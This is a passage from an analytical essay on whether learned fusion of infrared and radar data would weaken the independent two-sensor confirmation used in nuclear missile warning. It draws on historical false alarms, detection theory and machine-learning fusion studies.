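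Most of the remedies concerned computers and procedures. NORAD built a separate test facility for $16 million so that simulated attacks would no longer run on the live system, according to the US General Accounting Office (GAO) report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). In June 1980 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commanders not to raise their forces' readiness based on computer-generated threat data unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. A Pacific Command history released through the National Security Archive records the order. SAC's duty officers had previously alerted the bombers on any indication of attack, but under most conditions they now had to compare the sensors' direct data with NORAD's first.

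A learned fusion model would sit between the sensors and the officers, where these faults occurred. The officers would still need a separate route to each sensor.

### A real rocket that is not an attack

Nothing malfunctioned in the March 1980 alert. The Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, and early tracking data left the target of one uncertain. Odom wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the "fan" of places where it might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when officers determined that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

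A second sensor is little help when the missile is real but harmless, as with the Norwegian rocket of 1995. The two sensors' errors may well be independent conditional on whether a missile is in flight. But conditional only on there being no attack, their alarms are correlated, because a harmless missile can set off both. The covariance C may therefore be close to zero when the sensors have to detect a missile and much larger when they have to detect an attack.

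Barrett expects more events of this kind as ballistic missiles spread to more countries, or if the United States puts conventional warheads on converted ICBMs. Such events were common even in the Cold War. A declassified briefing on the 1980 alerts, published by the National Security Archive, mentions 50 to 60 Soviet test launches, most of which duty officers quickly dismissed because the missiles were heading in a harmless direction.

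One of Marsh's six conferences involved a real missile visible to both sensors. If one false alarm in six were like that, the expected wait would be about six years instead of 19,467. One event is far too few to estimate a rate, and this event would also have failed Marsh's other conditions, since officers worked out the impact points within minutes. Still, it suggests that a shared fraction of 1 per cent isn't unreasonably high.

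Premise 1 holds in these cases only if "errors" includes anything that can give an officer a false warning of attack, even a fault in a shared computer or the correct detection of a harmless rocket.

### Fault trees and the missing second sensor

Barrett and colleagues use a fault tree to estimate the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Analysts put the accident at the top of the tree and work down through the events that could lead to it. When several events must all happen, analysts join them with AND and multiply their probabilities. When any one of several events would be enough, they join them with OR and, if the events are rare, add their probabilities.

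In their tree, a mistaken launch in a calm period requires a false alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference, a decision to move to a missile attack conference, and a decision to launch. In a crisis, a lesser alarm can also reach the president if officers cannot resolve it in the time available for a decision. In their model, resolving an alarm takes between one and six minutes. For a submarine attack on the United States, their most likely figure for the time available is practically zero if both sensor families are required.

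The tree starts from the historical rate of threat assessment conferences and never joins a false infrared alarm to a false radar alarm. If those conferences had been joint false alarms, their count would include both coincidences and alarms with a shared cause, so starting from their rate would be a sensible way to include shared causes. The *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) does describe most of the conferences as joint false alarms.

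Marsh, however, writes that nobody had confirmed the threat in the conferences of 1978 to 1980, and the declassified record mostly supports this. Two of the alarms began in single radar systems. In June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer called the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. A White House table released through the National Security Archive lists such a conference as the response when NORAD detects a possible attack, and does not mention a second sensor. Barrett and colleagues therefore seem to start from too high a rate of corroborated false alarms, though their allowance for alarms that officers decline to promote may partly offset this.

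Marsh is less reliable on what the sensor sites detected. Marsh claims that the sites had no indication of a launch in any of the six cases. This cannot be right for Mount Hebo, where the radar generated the launch report, and it is doubtful for the Kuril missiles, because they were real.

The supplement also helps to explain why one sensor might be enough in a crisis. It quotes Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, meaning estimates of how likely an attack was. Positive indications from any two justified high confidence. Intelligence estimates are physically independent of the sensors, but in a severe crisis they would already point towards attack, so a false alarm from a single sensor would complete the pair. During a crisis, NORAD was also prepared to count an unexplained sensor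 outage as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it, so a broken radar could have seemed to confirm a false alarm from a satellite.

American forces spent 30 days on raised alert during the Cuban Missile Crisis. At Marsh's rate of one false alarm a year, the chance of at least one in 30 days is about 8 per cent.

### Whether partly independent evidence still confirms

Philosophers of science have studied a similar, more general question. The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that evidence from different sources supports a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of evidence from one source. Bovens and Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that the thesis has exceptions.

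In their model, a reliable instrument always gives the right answer and an unreliable one answers at random. They compare two positive results from a single instrument with one positive result from each of two independent instruments. Repeating a positive result on the same instrument has an extra benefit, because it suggests the instrument isn't answering at random. Suppose an instrument has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive result one time in ten. Two positive results from the same instrument are then 26 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, while two from separate instruments are only about 12 times as probable. If the chance of being reliable is 90 per cent, separate instruments give the stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 8,300 compared with about 900 for the single instrument.

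This exception probably matters little for missile warning, because a warning sensor's errors need not be random. In 1983, sunlit clouds caused the Soviet satellite system to report five missiles, and the fifth report was hardly better evidence than the first. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, changed the model so that unreliable sources were systematically biased, and independent sources again gave stronger confirmation than a single source. But Claveau also modeled partial independence and found that more independence does not always bring stronger confirmation.

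Marsh's figures give some idea of how much a partly independent radar helps in missile warning. If 1 per cent of false alarms strike both channels and the rest divide equally between infrared and radar, about 2 per cent of false infrared alarms come with a false radar alarm. If the radar would also detect 90 per cent of real attacks, then once the infrared alarm has sounded, a radar alarm is about 45 times as probable in an attack as without one. It would be about 35,000 times as probable if both could be wrong only by chance coincidence. A shared cause behind 1 per cent of false alarms therefore reduces this ratio by more than 99 per cent, though the radar is still a useful check on the satellites. The ratio alone does not determine how far a commander's belief in an attack should rise.

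## Requiring both sensors compared with adding up their evidence

A radar detector that reports only "alarm" or "no alarm" discards most of what it measured. An echo far above the threshold counts the same as one barely above it, and an echo just below the threshold counts the same as no echo. The strongest argument for a fused model is that it can use the discarded information.

Under a both-sensors rule, the system confirms an alarm only if each sensor's detector alarms by itself, so either sensor can block it. NORAD's requirement for a high-confidence report is a both-sensors rule. A summed-evidence rule adds up the evidence from both sensors, so a strong signal from one can make up for a weak signal from the other.

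### The Neyman-Pearson argument

Write x for the infrared reading and z for the radar reading. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable those readings are in an attack than without one:

L(x, z) = P(x, z | attack) / P(x, z | no attack)

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for a given false-alarm rate, no rule detects more attacks than one that alarms whenever this ratio exceeds a fixed threshold. Each pair of readings that triggers an alarm adds its probability without an attack to the false-alarm rate and its probability during an attack to the detection rate. A rule therefore detects the most attacks if it alarms on the pairs with the highest ratio of the second probability to the first, adding pairs in descending order until it reaches the allowed false-alarm rate.

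A rule that uses only the two sensors' verdicts cannot beat the best rule that uses all their data, because the verdicts are themselves computed from that data. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, a review of the theory, accept that combining verdicts performs worse than sending all the data to one processor, but say that good processing at each sensor can make the loss small. The loss occurs because verdicts carry less detail than the data. *Low-complexity Distributed Detection with One-bit Memory Under Neyman-Pearson Criterion* (2021) notes that with n yes-or-no verdicts the likelihood ratio can take at most 2ⁿ values, which means at most four for two sensors.

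If the two sensors' errors are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add:

log L(x, z) = log L₁(x) + log L₂(z)

In that case the best possible rule is a summed-evidence rule. But the proof assumes that whoever calculates the ratios has the right probabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose each sensor gives one number per look, averaging 0 without an attack and 4 with one. The two sensors have independent, bell-shaped noise, each with a variance of 1. The designers allow one false alarm in a million looks, which is about three a year if the system looks every ten seconds.

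Under the both-sensors rule, each detector can have a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, because the two rates multiply to one in a million. That puts each threshold at 3.09. Each detector then catches about 82 per cent of attacks, and both catch the same attack about 67 per cent of the time.

For the summed-evidence rule, the log likelihood ratio is 4(x + z) − 16, so adding the two readings is enough. An alarm threshold of 6.72 on the sum keeps the false-alarm rate at one in a million, and the sum exceeds that threshold in about 82 per cent of attacks.

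No other way of combining the verdicts would close this gap. Viswanathan and Varshney show that with independent observations, the best rule never cancels an alarm because another sensor has also raised one. With two sensors, the remaining options are to require both alarms, accept either, or use only one sensor. At the same false-alarm rate, accepting either would detect 34 per cent of attacks and using one sensor would detect 23 per cent. Requiring both is therefore the best use of the verdicts here, and the missing 15 percentage points are lost by turning readings into verdicts.

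The price depends on the strength of the signal.

| Average reading in an attack | One sensor alone | Both-sensors rule | Summed-evidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% | 2% | 3% |
| 3 | 4% | 22% | 30% |
| 4 | 23% | 67% | 82% |
| 5 | 60% | 94% | 99% |
| 6 | 89% | 99.6% | 99.99% |

When the signal is very weak neither rule works, and when it is strong both do. Adding up the evidence helps most in between.

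### A fault on one sensor

Suppose there is no attack, but a fault pushes the infrared reading to 7 while the radar reading stays at 0. The sum is 7, which is over 6.72, so the summed-evidence rule raises an alarm. The both-sensors rule does not, because 0 is far below the radar's threshold.

The summed-evidence rule included the radar's evidence against an attack. A radar reading of 0 is about 3,000 times more probable without an attack than with one. But the rule treats an infrared reading of 7 as 485 million times more probable with an attack than without one. The combined ratio is about 163,000 in favor of an attack, which is above the rule's alarm threshold of about 54,000.

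The radar can no longer block an alarm because the rule adds up evidence. The rule involves no machine learning, and an officer doing the sum on paper would get the same result. An objection to a learned fusion model on these grounds therefore applies equally to a fixed formula that adds up scores.

The figure of 485 million is doubtful, however, because it depends on the assumption that the noise is bell-shaped. Under that assumption, a reading of 7 would occur without an attack about once in 780 billion looks. Broken electronics or sunlit clouds could easily produce such readings more often. Suppose each sensor also has a one-in-100,000 chance per look of a fault that produces any reading between 0 and 10 with equal probability. The summed-evidence rule's false-alarm rate then rises from one in a million to about 7.6 in a million, while the both-sensors rule's rate rises by only about 1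 per cent.

If the designers include such faults in the likelihood ratio, the pair of readings 7 and 0 scores only about 1.5, far too low for an alarm. The best rule under the corrected probabilities comes close to giving the radar a block. So the Neyman-Pearson argument favours simple addition over a block only if the designers are right to ignore faults, and missile warning has had too few false alarms for anyone to know how often each kind of fault occurs.

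Viswanathan and Varshney describe a similar choice for radio receivers with several antennas. Engineers who know the statistics of every signal can combine the raw signals in the best way. If conditions vary too much, it is more robust to decide on each antenna's signal first and then combine the decisions.

### What a trained model adds

A network trained on enough examples with a standard error measure outputs a score close to the probability of an attack, given both sensors' readings and the mix of cases in its training data. This probability rises with the likelihood ratio, so setting a threshold on the score is roughly a Neyman-Pearson test, using probabilities learned from examples instead of assumed by an engineer.

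In the worked example, the formula shows that one extra unit of infrared signal makes up for one missing unit of radar signal. A network also has a trade-off between the sensors, but nobody wrote it down, and it can differ from one pair of readings to the next.

The best rule also depends on the training data. If radar readings in the recorded launches averaged only 2, with everything else unchanged, the best rule would count each unit of infrared signal twice as heavily as a unit of radar signal. With the radar at 0, the infrared reading needed for an alarm would then fall from 6.7 to 5.3. If the military later installed a better radar, the model would keep giving radar too little weight until somebody retrained it.

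The training data may not show what the model should do when the sensors disagree. Suppose every recorded launch gave high readings on both sensors and every quiet period gave low readings on both. The both-sensors rule, the summed-evidence rule and a rule that ignored the radar could all classify these examples perfectly, so the training error would not distinguish between them. The model's answer to readings of 7 and 0 would then be a by-product of how the engineers built and trained it.

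With enough recorded faults, training might produce a better rule than anyone could write by hand, since no engineer knows the true distribution of faults. This argument for learning doesn't apply to missile warning, which has too few faults to learn from.

### Dim and manoeuvring missiles

An ordinary ICBM launch is so bright that fusion can hardly improve its detection. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) models an infrared satellite in geostationary orbit, also with a false-alarm probability of one in a million. The signal from an ICBM's plume is about 780,000 times stronger than the noise, so detection is practically certain. The signal from the airframe of an SR-71, a very fast reconnaissance aircraft, is 7.8 times stronger than the noise, and the satellite detects it 99.89 per cent of the time. It almost never detects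 a civilian jet, which is ten times dimmer than the SR-71. Adding up evidence therefore helps only with a fairly narrow range of dim targets.

Hypersonic glide vehicles may fall within it. These separate from their rocket boosters and then manoeuvre towards the target. The Congressional Research Service expects the United States to detect the booster's launch but not to be able to predict the glider's path (*Defense Primer*, 2026). Its *Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025) reports that most ground radars cannot detect hypersonic weapons until late in flight, and quotes a former Pentagon research chief as saying that they are "10 to 20 times dimmer" than the usual targets of geostationary satellites. Gliders also cross from one radar's field of view to the next too quickly for a continuous track, according to Air University (2026). The hot, ionised gas around them may also interfere with radar,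 which is one reason Withington (2025) explores networks of radar, infrared, acoustic and other sensors in *Hypersonic Aircraft*.

Researchers disagree about how dim the gliders are. Tracy and Wright, in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, calculated that existing space sensors could detect them for most of their flight. Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, re-examined that claim by simulating gas flow around a generic glider.

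Tracking research supports the idea that thresholds discard information about faint targets. A conventional tracker first selects the readings above a threshold and then joins them into a path. *Association-Based Track-Before-Detect with Object Contribution Probabilities* (2025) notes that the first step inevitably loses some information. Track-before-detect instead works on the data before any threshold is applied. A faint target might never cross the threshold in any single scan, but ten faint returns along a plausible path are hard to explain as noise. *A Multi-Target Track-Before-Detect Particle Filter Using Superpositional Data in Non-Gaussian Noise* (2020) describes the approach as "significantly advantageous" when the signal is weak.

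Much of the benefit of adding up evidence comes from combining readings over time, which a radar or a satellite can do with its own data alone. Suppose each detector in the worked example averages many looks at a faint target before reporting whether it has detected one. To detect 99 per cent of attacks at the same false-alarm rate, the both-sensors rule needs about 28 per cent more looks than the summed-evidence rule. If the summed-evidence rule takes 60 seconds, the both-sensors rule takes about 77.

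The Pentagon wants speed as well as accuracy. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that its Defense Innovation Unit is seeking software to fuse radar, satellite imagery, video and intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts". The software should display a result within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The requirements Peck reports do not include a separate verdict from each sensor. The project covers space and missile threats in general, and Peck presents it as a tool for missile defence, so it is not evidence of a plan to fuse the sensors for reporting a nuclear attack. It is still the clearest recent sign that the American military wants fused alerts of this kind.

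### What a missed or late detection costs

*Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) shows how late confirmation by a second sensor can reduce the time left before detonation. Such a system puts a warhead into low orbit and brings it down before it completes a full orbit. In the paper's timeline for an ordinary ICBM, radar confirms the attack after 10 minutes and the warhead detonates after 30, leaving 20 minutes. For the orbital weapon, radar confirms the attack after 15 minutes and the warhead detonates after 20, leaving 5 minutes.

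According to Wright and Fetter, launch under attack, as Marsh called it, is still American doctrine for silo-based missiles. A late radar detection therefore delays the earliest possible launch, and a missed detection rules out launching under attack. The United States could still retaliate, because Wright and Fetter find it extremely difficult to imagine an attack that would destroy a large fraction of its nuclear forces. They worry more about a strike on the president and the main command centres, which might take as few as five warheads. If the attacker disguised the weapon as a satellite launch, there might be only four to nine minutes of warning.

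Fusion would do little about either problem. The orbital weapon flies so low that a radar might detect it at only about 1,000 kilometres, instead of the usual 4,000 to 5,000. Until then the radar has no data to add, so a model that alarmed earlier would be relying on infrared alone. In the disguised attack, the satellites would detect the launch, but analysts would misjudge its purpose.

The 15-point gap in the worked example also shrinks with several missiles. If misses are independent, the both-sensors rule would detect at least one of five missiles 99.6 per cent of the time, and the summed-evidence rule 99.98 per cent. The gap matters most for a single launcher, and one launcher could carry all the warheads for a strike on the leadership.

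For missile defence, adding up the evidence makes sense because a false alarm may waste an interceptor, while a miss may result in the loss of a city. For warning of nuclear attack, a false alarm could start a war, while a missed attack would leave most of the retaliatory force intact. It therefore seems reasonable to require both sensors for nuclear warning, accepting some missed or late detections so that either sensor can block a false alarm.

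### Building a block into a fused model

Defenders of fusion can reply that a fused model could also learn to block a warning when the radar detects nothing. Engineers could train it on many examples with a strong infrared signal and no radar echo, labeled "no attack". But a real missile produces the same readings in its first minutes, before it rises above the radar's horizon, so the model would also need data on whether the radar could have detected a missile at that place and time. Even then, training would only make the block likely, and an infrared signal stronger than any in the examples might still override it.

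A guarantee that no alarm sounds without evidence from both sensors has to come from the structure of the model. Engineers could give each sensor its own branch and use the lower of the two branches' scores as the final score, so that a low score from either would block the alarm. But if they trained the branches only on the final score, the radar branch could learn to give a high score to almost everything, and the infrared score alone would then decide almost every alarm. To prevent this, the engineers would have to train and test each branch on its own sensor's data, which brings the design close to two separate detectors.

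They could also keep the summed score and add a minimum for each sensor. In the worked example, they could require a sum above 6.72 and a reading of at least 2 from each sensor before the system alarms.

| Rule | Attacks detected | Chance that a false reading of 7 on one sensor causes an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Summed evidence | 82% | 61% |
| Summed evidence with a minimum of 2 on each sensor | 81% | 2.3% |
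| Both sensors | 67% | 0.1% |

The minimum lowers the detection rate by about one percentage point and stops nearly all the alarms that a single faulty reading would cause. On these figures, a system can let a low reading from one sensor block an alarm and still keep most of the benefit of fusion. But a radar reading of 2 is weak confirmation, since noise alone exceeds it about once in 44 looks, and an officer should not report it as a separate detection by radar. The minimum also works only if the radar reading comes from radar data alone. Somebody would have to choose the minimum, test it against realistic faults and decide whether anyone may lower it in a crisis.

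## Early, intermediate and late fusion in trained networks

A trained network may or may not contain a score based on radar data alone, depending on where it joins the radar and infrared data streams and how engineers train it. Premise 2, that joint training gives the streams shared causes of error, therefore needs to be assessed separately for each design.

### One launch through three designs

Suppose a satellite and a radar follow the same missile. The satellite's infrared track is a list of times, directions and brightnesses, while the radar track is a list of times, directions, distances and speeds.

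In early fusion, engineers convert the infrared and radar tracks to one clock and one set of coordinates and stack them into a single table, so that each row holds both sensors' measurements for one moment. The network's first layer adds up numbers from the whole row. If one of its units computes 0.8 × brightness + 0.3 × speed, nobody can recover the brightness and speed terms from the result, and no later part of the network handles radar data alone. De Zan, Tavaris and colleagues (2026) fused pictures of drones this way in *Early versus Late RGB–Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection*, replacing the blue channel of a colour photograph with a thermal image so that an unmodified image detector could process the result.

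In intermediate fusion, each sensor has its own branch of the network. The branch turns that sensor's track into features, which are numbers it has learned to compute because they help with the task. For example, one radar feature might respond to steady acceleration. The network can then combine the features from the two branches in several ways.

- Concatenation puts the two lists of features end to end and passes them to further layers.
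- Attention uses features from one sensor to decide how much weight each part of the other sensor's data gets.
- A shared map places both sets of features on one grid of space, so that whatever the sensors detected in the same place falls into the same cell. *SGDet3D++* (2026) describes this as common in vehicles that combine radar and cameras, usually with a bird's-eye map.

Attention can make one sensor's contribution depend on the other while the system is running. Chang, Jouaber and Zhang (2026), in *mmTherm*, built a system that works out a person's position and pose from a radar and a small thermal camera. For each joint of the body, a radar point gets the attention score

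ℓ = s + β cos θ − γP

Here s measures how well the features match, and θ is the angle between the radar point and the direction in which the thermal image places the joint. P is a penalty for points outside the body's outline in the thermal image, and β and γ cannot be negative. The network therefore favours radar points in the direction given by the thermal image. In a warning system of this design, a sunlit cloud would increase the weight of any radar clutter in its direction, making the radar data more likely to appear to confirm the satellite's mistake.

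In late fusion, each branch works all the way to a score of its own, a(x) for infrared and b(z) for radar. The last layer only adds them up, with a constant c:

s = a(x) + b(z) + c

This is a summed-evidence rule. After training, infrared data cannot affect the radar score b(z), so an officer could in principle read that score separately.

Decision-level fusion may use the same formula, but engineers train each detector separately, against its own errors, before combining the scores.

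### Joint training couples the branches

The literature uses "late fusion" for two arrangements. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the term for a network that concatenates radar and camera features after separate branches. *MILES* (2025) and De Zan and colleagues use it for decision-level fusion, which combines the predictions of several models. A reader who knows only that a warning system uses late fusion therefore cannot tell whether its detectors were trained separately. The same ambiguity affects one of the indicators that Richter and Tom propose for China, the existence of AI-enabled "dual algorithms", because a jointly trained network with two branches would look like two algorithms on a diagram.

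The coupling is easy to write down. Let y be 1 for an attack and 0 for no attack, and let p be the probability of an attack that the network calculates from its combined score, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With the usual error measure, each training example pushes the radar score up or down in proportion to

y − p

*On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a network of this kind, the update to one branch depends on the other branch only through this shared error term. A separately trained radar detector would instead have the error term y − p_b, where p_b is computed from the radar score alone.

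Two invented cases show the effect, with c set to zero. First, suppose a real launch gives an infrared score of 4 and a radar score of 0, which indicates neither a launch nor the absence of one. The joint network's probability is 0.982, so its error is 0.018. If the radar detector were trained separately, its probability and error would both be 0.5, and training would correct it about 28 times as strongly. This is one way a branch can end up poorly trained.

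Now suppose there is no attack, but a sunlit cloud gives an infrared score of 4 while the radar score is −1. The joint network gives a 0.95 probability of attack, whereas the radar detector alone would give 0.27. Joint training therefore pushes the radar score down about 3.5 times as hard as separate training would, so in this case the radar branch learns to offset the infrared branch's error rather than repeat it.

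Engineers can give each branch its own error measure in addition to the joint one. This helps the weaker branch but does not separate the two branches. Wei and Hu (2024), in *MMPareto*, found that on videos with sound, the joint error and the video branch's own error could pull that branch's weights in conflicting directions.

Training the branches first, freezing their weights, and then training only the layers that combine them keeps the branches more separate. Chang and colleagues do this in the first stage of their system. *Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV Classification Based on Feature Maps* (2024) describes a related design for classifying drones, in which already trained thermal, optical and radar networks feed a separate fusion network. Training the combining layers cannot change the frozen radar branch, though those layers can still give its output no weight.

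### What the two streams share

| Shared item | Early fusion | Intermediate fusion | Late fusion with joint training | Separately trained detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment in time and position | Before the first layer | Before the features meet | To pair training examples | To match the verdicts |
| Labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Simulated launches | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Weights | All | Those after the join | Last layer only | None |
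| Training objective | One | One | One | One each |
| Alarm threshold | One | One | One | One each |

An error in alignment can make two unrelated detections look like one missile. Separate detectors have the same problem, because a person or program still has to determine whether two alarms concern the same event. The drone system that De Zan and colleagues built uses two separate detectors and merges detections whose centres lie within 50 pixels of each other. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports that aligning thermal and visible images often worked for one drone while other objects stayed misaligned. An attack with many missiles could cause the same problem.

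A fault in shared weights distorts the evidence from both sensors at once. A shared threshold does not make the branches' errors coincide, but it means that neither sensor raises its own alarm.

A wrong label affects both branches through the correction y − p. If a space launch is labeled as an attack, y is 1 instead of 0, so the correction is positive for both. The infrared branch learns to give that kind of plume a higher score, and the radar branch learns to do the same for that kind of path. When a similar rocket flies again, both scores rise. Scattered mistakes do less harm because they contain no consistent pattern to learn. Separate training doesn't protect against systematic mistakes, because two detectors trained on the same wrong labels are corrected in the same wrong direction.

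Researchers often use one sensor's data to label another's. *CoVeRaP* (2025), which combines radars on several vehicles, bases its radar labels on GPS and camera data. *A2A-UAV* (2026), a collection of drone recordings, suggests transferring boxes drawn on visible-light images to the thermal images and linking radar points to the same visual targets. A review, *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026), lists supervision across sensors as one of three main approaches to detecting objects with radar.

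Engineers in missile warning might want to do the same, because the satellites detect far more launches than the radars do. If they used satellite detections to label radar recordings, and 2 per cent of the "launches" were really sunlit clouds with nothing on the radar, the radar detector would learn that launches sometimes produce no radar return. In the earlier worked example, a radar reading of 0 was about 3,000 times more probable without an attack than with one. With these labels, the detector would learn a ratio of only about 50. Past infrared errors would therefore make the radar's evidence against a false infrared alarm about 60 times weaker.

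A simulator has a similar effect because it generates both recordings from the same simulated flight. If its rocket motors are too powerful, the infrared branch is trained on plumes that are too bright and the radar branch on climbs that are too fast, so both may miss a real missile that is dimmer and slower. If its examples of "no attack" include clouds and noise but no research rockets, neither branch is trained to classify a rocket like the Norwegian one of 1995 as harmless. Using two simulators with different assumptions would reduce this risk, but training two detectors separately on the same simulator would not.

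### Comparisons of the fusion levels

The public comparisons come from other fields. The closest in sensor type is by Chang and colleagues, who combined radar with a 32-by-24-pixel thermal image to locate a human body. They compared a jointly trained feature-fusion network with a radar-only network. For people who also appeared in the training data, the average error was 63 millimetres with fusion and 97 with radar alone. For two people absent from the training data, it was 156 with fusion and 154 with radar alone.

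The error in distance is more telling because radar measures distance directly. On new people, the fused network's error was 124 millimetres, up from 47 on familiar people. The radar-only network's error on new people was 61 millimetres, about half as large, although the fused network also had radar data. Chang and colleagues suggest that the fused network had learned relationships specific to its training data.

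The researchers' own system, whose branches were trained first and then frozen, located new people with an average error of 95 millimetres. This result doesn't isolate the effect of separate training, because the system also uses explicit geometry and is 8.5 times smaller than the jointly trained network. One variant partly separates these factors. It replaced the thermal geometry with learned features but still started from the radar branch's position estimate, and its distance error stayed at 57 millimetres. Keeping the radar estimate intact therefore seems to have mattered more for distance accuracy than the geometry did.

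Early fusion outperformed two separate detectors in the drone comparison by De Zan and colleagues. On 400 aligned pairs of images, it achieved a mean average precision (a score that penalises both missed objects and false detections) of 75.7 per cent, against 72 per cent for the separate detectors, and found 83 per cent of the drones, against 77 per cent. However, the two-detector system accepted a detection from either camera, so the comparison does not test a rule that requires detections from both sensors. The thermal data also added little in their preliminary test, where the detector scored 97.8 per cent with fusion and 97 per cent on colour photographs alone.

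*Fusion or Confusion?* (2025), a study of wildlife detection, found that early fusion of visible and thermal images missed fewer animals but produced more false detections than visible images alone. Nuclear warning should instead accept more missed detections in exchange for fewer false ones.

The case for combining sensors is stronger in vehicles, although more elaborate designs do not always improve accuracy much. *CVFusion* (2025) reports that joining radar and camera features on a bird's-eye map greatly improved on either sensor alone, while letting the radar guide the camera features added 0.6 percentage points. In *Sparse4D-Radar* (2026), simple concatenation reached a mean average precision of 47.01 per cent, compared with 40.22 per cent for attention between the sensors. Designers may therefore lose little accuracy by not letting one sensor guide the other.

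*Real-World Deployment of Cloud-based Autonomous Mobility Systems for Outdoor and Indoor Environments* (2025) compares early and late fusion of data from several roadside stations. Early fusion detected vehicles in sunshine with an average precision of 0.996, compared with 0.918 for late fusion, and the gap was similar in heavy snow. Each station combines lidar (a laser rangefinder) with a camera even in the late design, so the gap does not measure how much performance is lost by keeping sensor types separate.

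Adding a second sensor does not guarantee an improvement. In *Now We Know?* (2026), one model's best result on a flood-mapping test fell from 0.910 with optical satellite images alone to 0.896 when radar images were added through a simple form of fusion.

*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (Burenko and Vetrov, 2026) probably has the fairest test of joint against separate training, because the jointly and separately trained models had the same number of weights. On recordings of actors expressing emotions, plain late fusion with joint training was right 56.7 per cent of the time, intermediate fusion 58.9 per cent, and the best of several methods for repairing joint training 65.0 per cent. Averaging the scores of separately trained audio and video networks was right 71.1 per cent of the time. Burenko and Vetrov attribute the gain to the networks making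 different errors.

Joint training did better on two of the other tasks. In classifying sentiment as one of two types, it scored 80.0 per cent, compared with 77.2 for small separate networks. The other task was recognising hateful memes, whose meaning can depend on the picture and the words together. Detecting a missile launch depends less on combining inputs, since either sensor can detect it alone.

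None of these scores transfers directly to missile warning. They are averages over kinds of objects that also appear in the training data, but nobody has training data that includes a real attack. The scores also give almost no information about rare false alarms. A system that raised no false alarms on 400 quiet images could still, at 95 per cent confidence, have a false-alarm rate as high as one in 133, while the earlier worked example allowed one in a million.

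The result on new people is the most useful guide, because a warning model's first real attack would be an unfamiliar case. When only the people were new, the average error over the whole body was 119 millimetres for Chang and colleagues' system and 178 for the joint network. When the activities were new as well, the system's advantage shrank, with errors of 193 millimetres against 225.

### Whether joint training makes errors coincide

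Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization*, come closest to testing premise 2 directly. They trained two-branch networks on five video datasets, most with sound, and had each branch make predictions by itself. They then measured the difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical.

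| Data | Joint training | Separate training | Training that rewards alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 0.478 | 0.312 | 0.284 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.423 |
| AVE | 0.562 | 0.462 | 0.452 |
| VGGSound | 0.620 | 0.526 | 0.513 |
| UCF101 | 0.584 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

Jointly trained branches disagreed more than separately trained ones on all five collections. This does not by itself refute premise 2, because a branch that has learned little will disagree with one that has learned a lot. On CREMA-D, the emotion recordings, the jointly trained visual branch was right only 26.5 per cent of the time on its own, against 74.9 per cent after separate training. Two good detectors also often agree because both are right, and Yu and colleagues did not measure agreement on errors alone.

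Their new training method, in the last column, rewards links between the two branches' features. On CREMA-D its branches were about as accurate as separately trained ones, but their predictions were closer together. If two detectors agree more often without being right more often, they must be wrong together more often, or wrong in more similar ways. However, the new method also made the predictions less certain, which by itself brings them closer together. The result is therefore weak evidence that a training objective can align errors. It also comes from an objective designed to reward alignment, unlike the objective in ordinary joint training.

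*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found the opposite tendency in groups of networks that all receive the same input, unlike networks fed by two different sensors. Joint training led the networks to bias their outputs in opposite directions, so that the biases cancelled in the average. Removing each network's constant bias typically eliminated about half of the apparent variety among them. Dropping a few networks from the group sharply increased its error. On a standard image test, five jointly trained networks were right 62.74 per cent of the time, compared with 68.10 per cent for five trained separately.

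Errors that cancel improve the combined score on familiar data, but a radar branch that relies on the infrared branch to cancel its bias is useless as a separate check. Premise 2 is therefore right that joint training makes common errors possible, but these experiments do not establish that it makes them more frequent. They show more clearly that joint training can leave a branch unable to reach the right answer alone. The best reasons to expect infrared and radar errors to coincide are shared labels and shared simulators, and separate training removes neither. Settling this would require training infrared and radar branches jointly and separately on the same data, then counting how often both gave a false alarm on the same event.

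## When one sensor dominates a jointly trained model

A jointly trained model can receive accurate data from two sensors and still base nearly every answer on one of them. This is called modality dominance (a modality is one type of sensor data, here infrared or radar). The network learns to interpret one modality well and either learns little from the other or gives it little weight.

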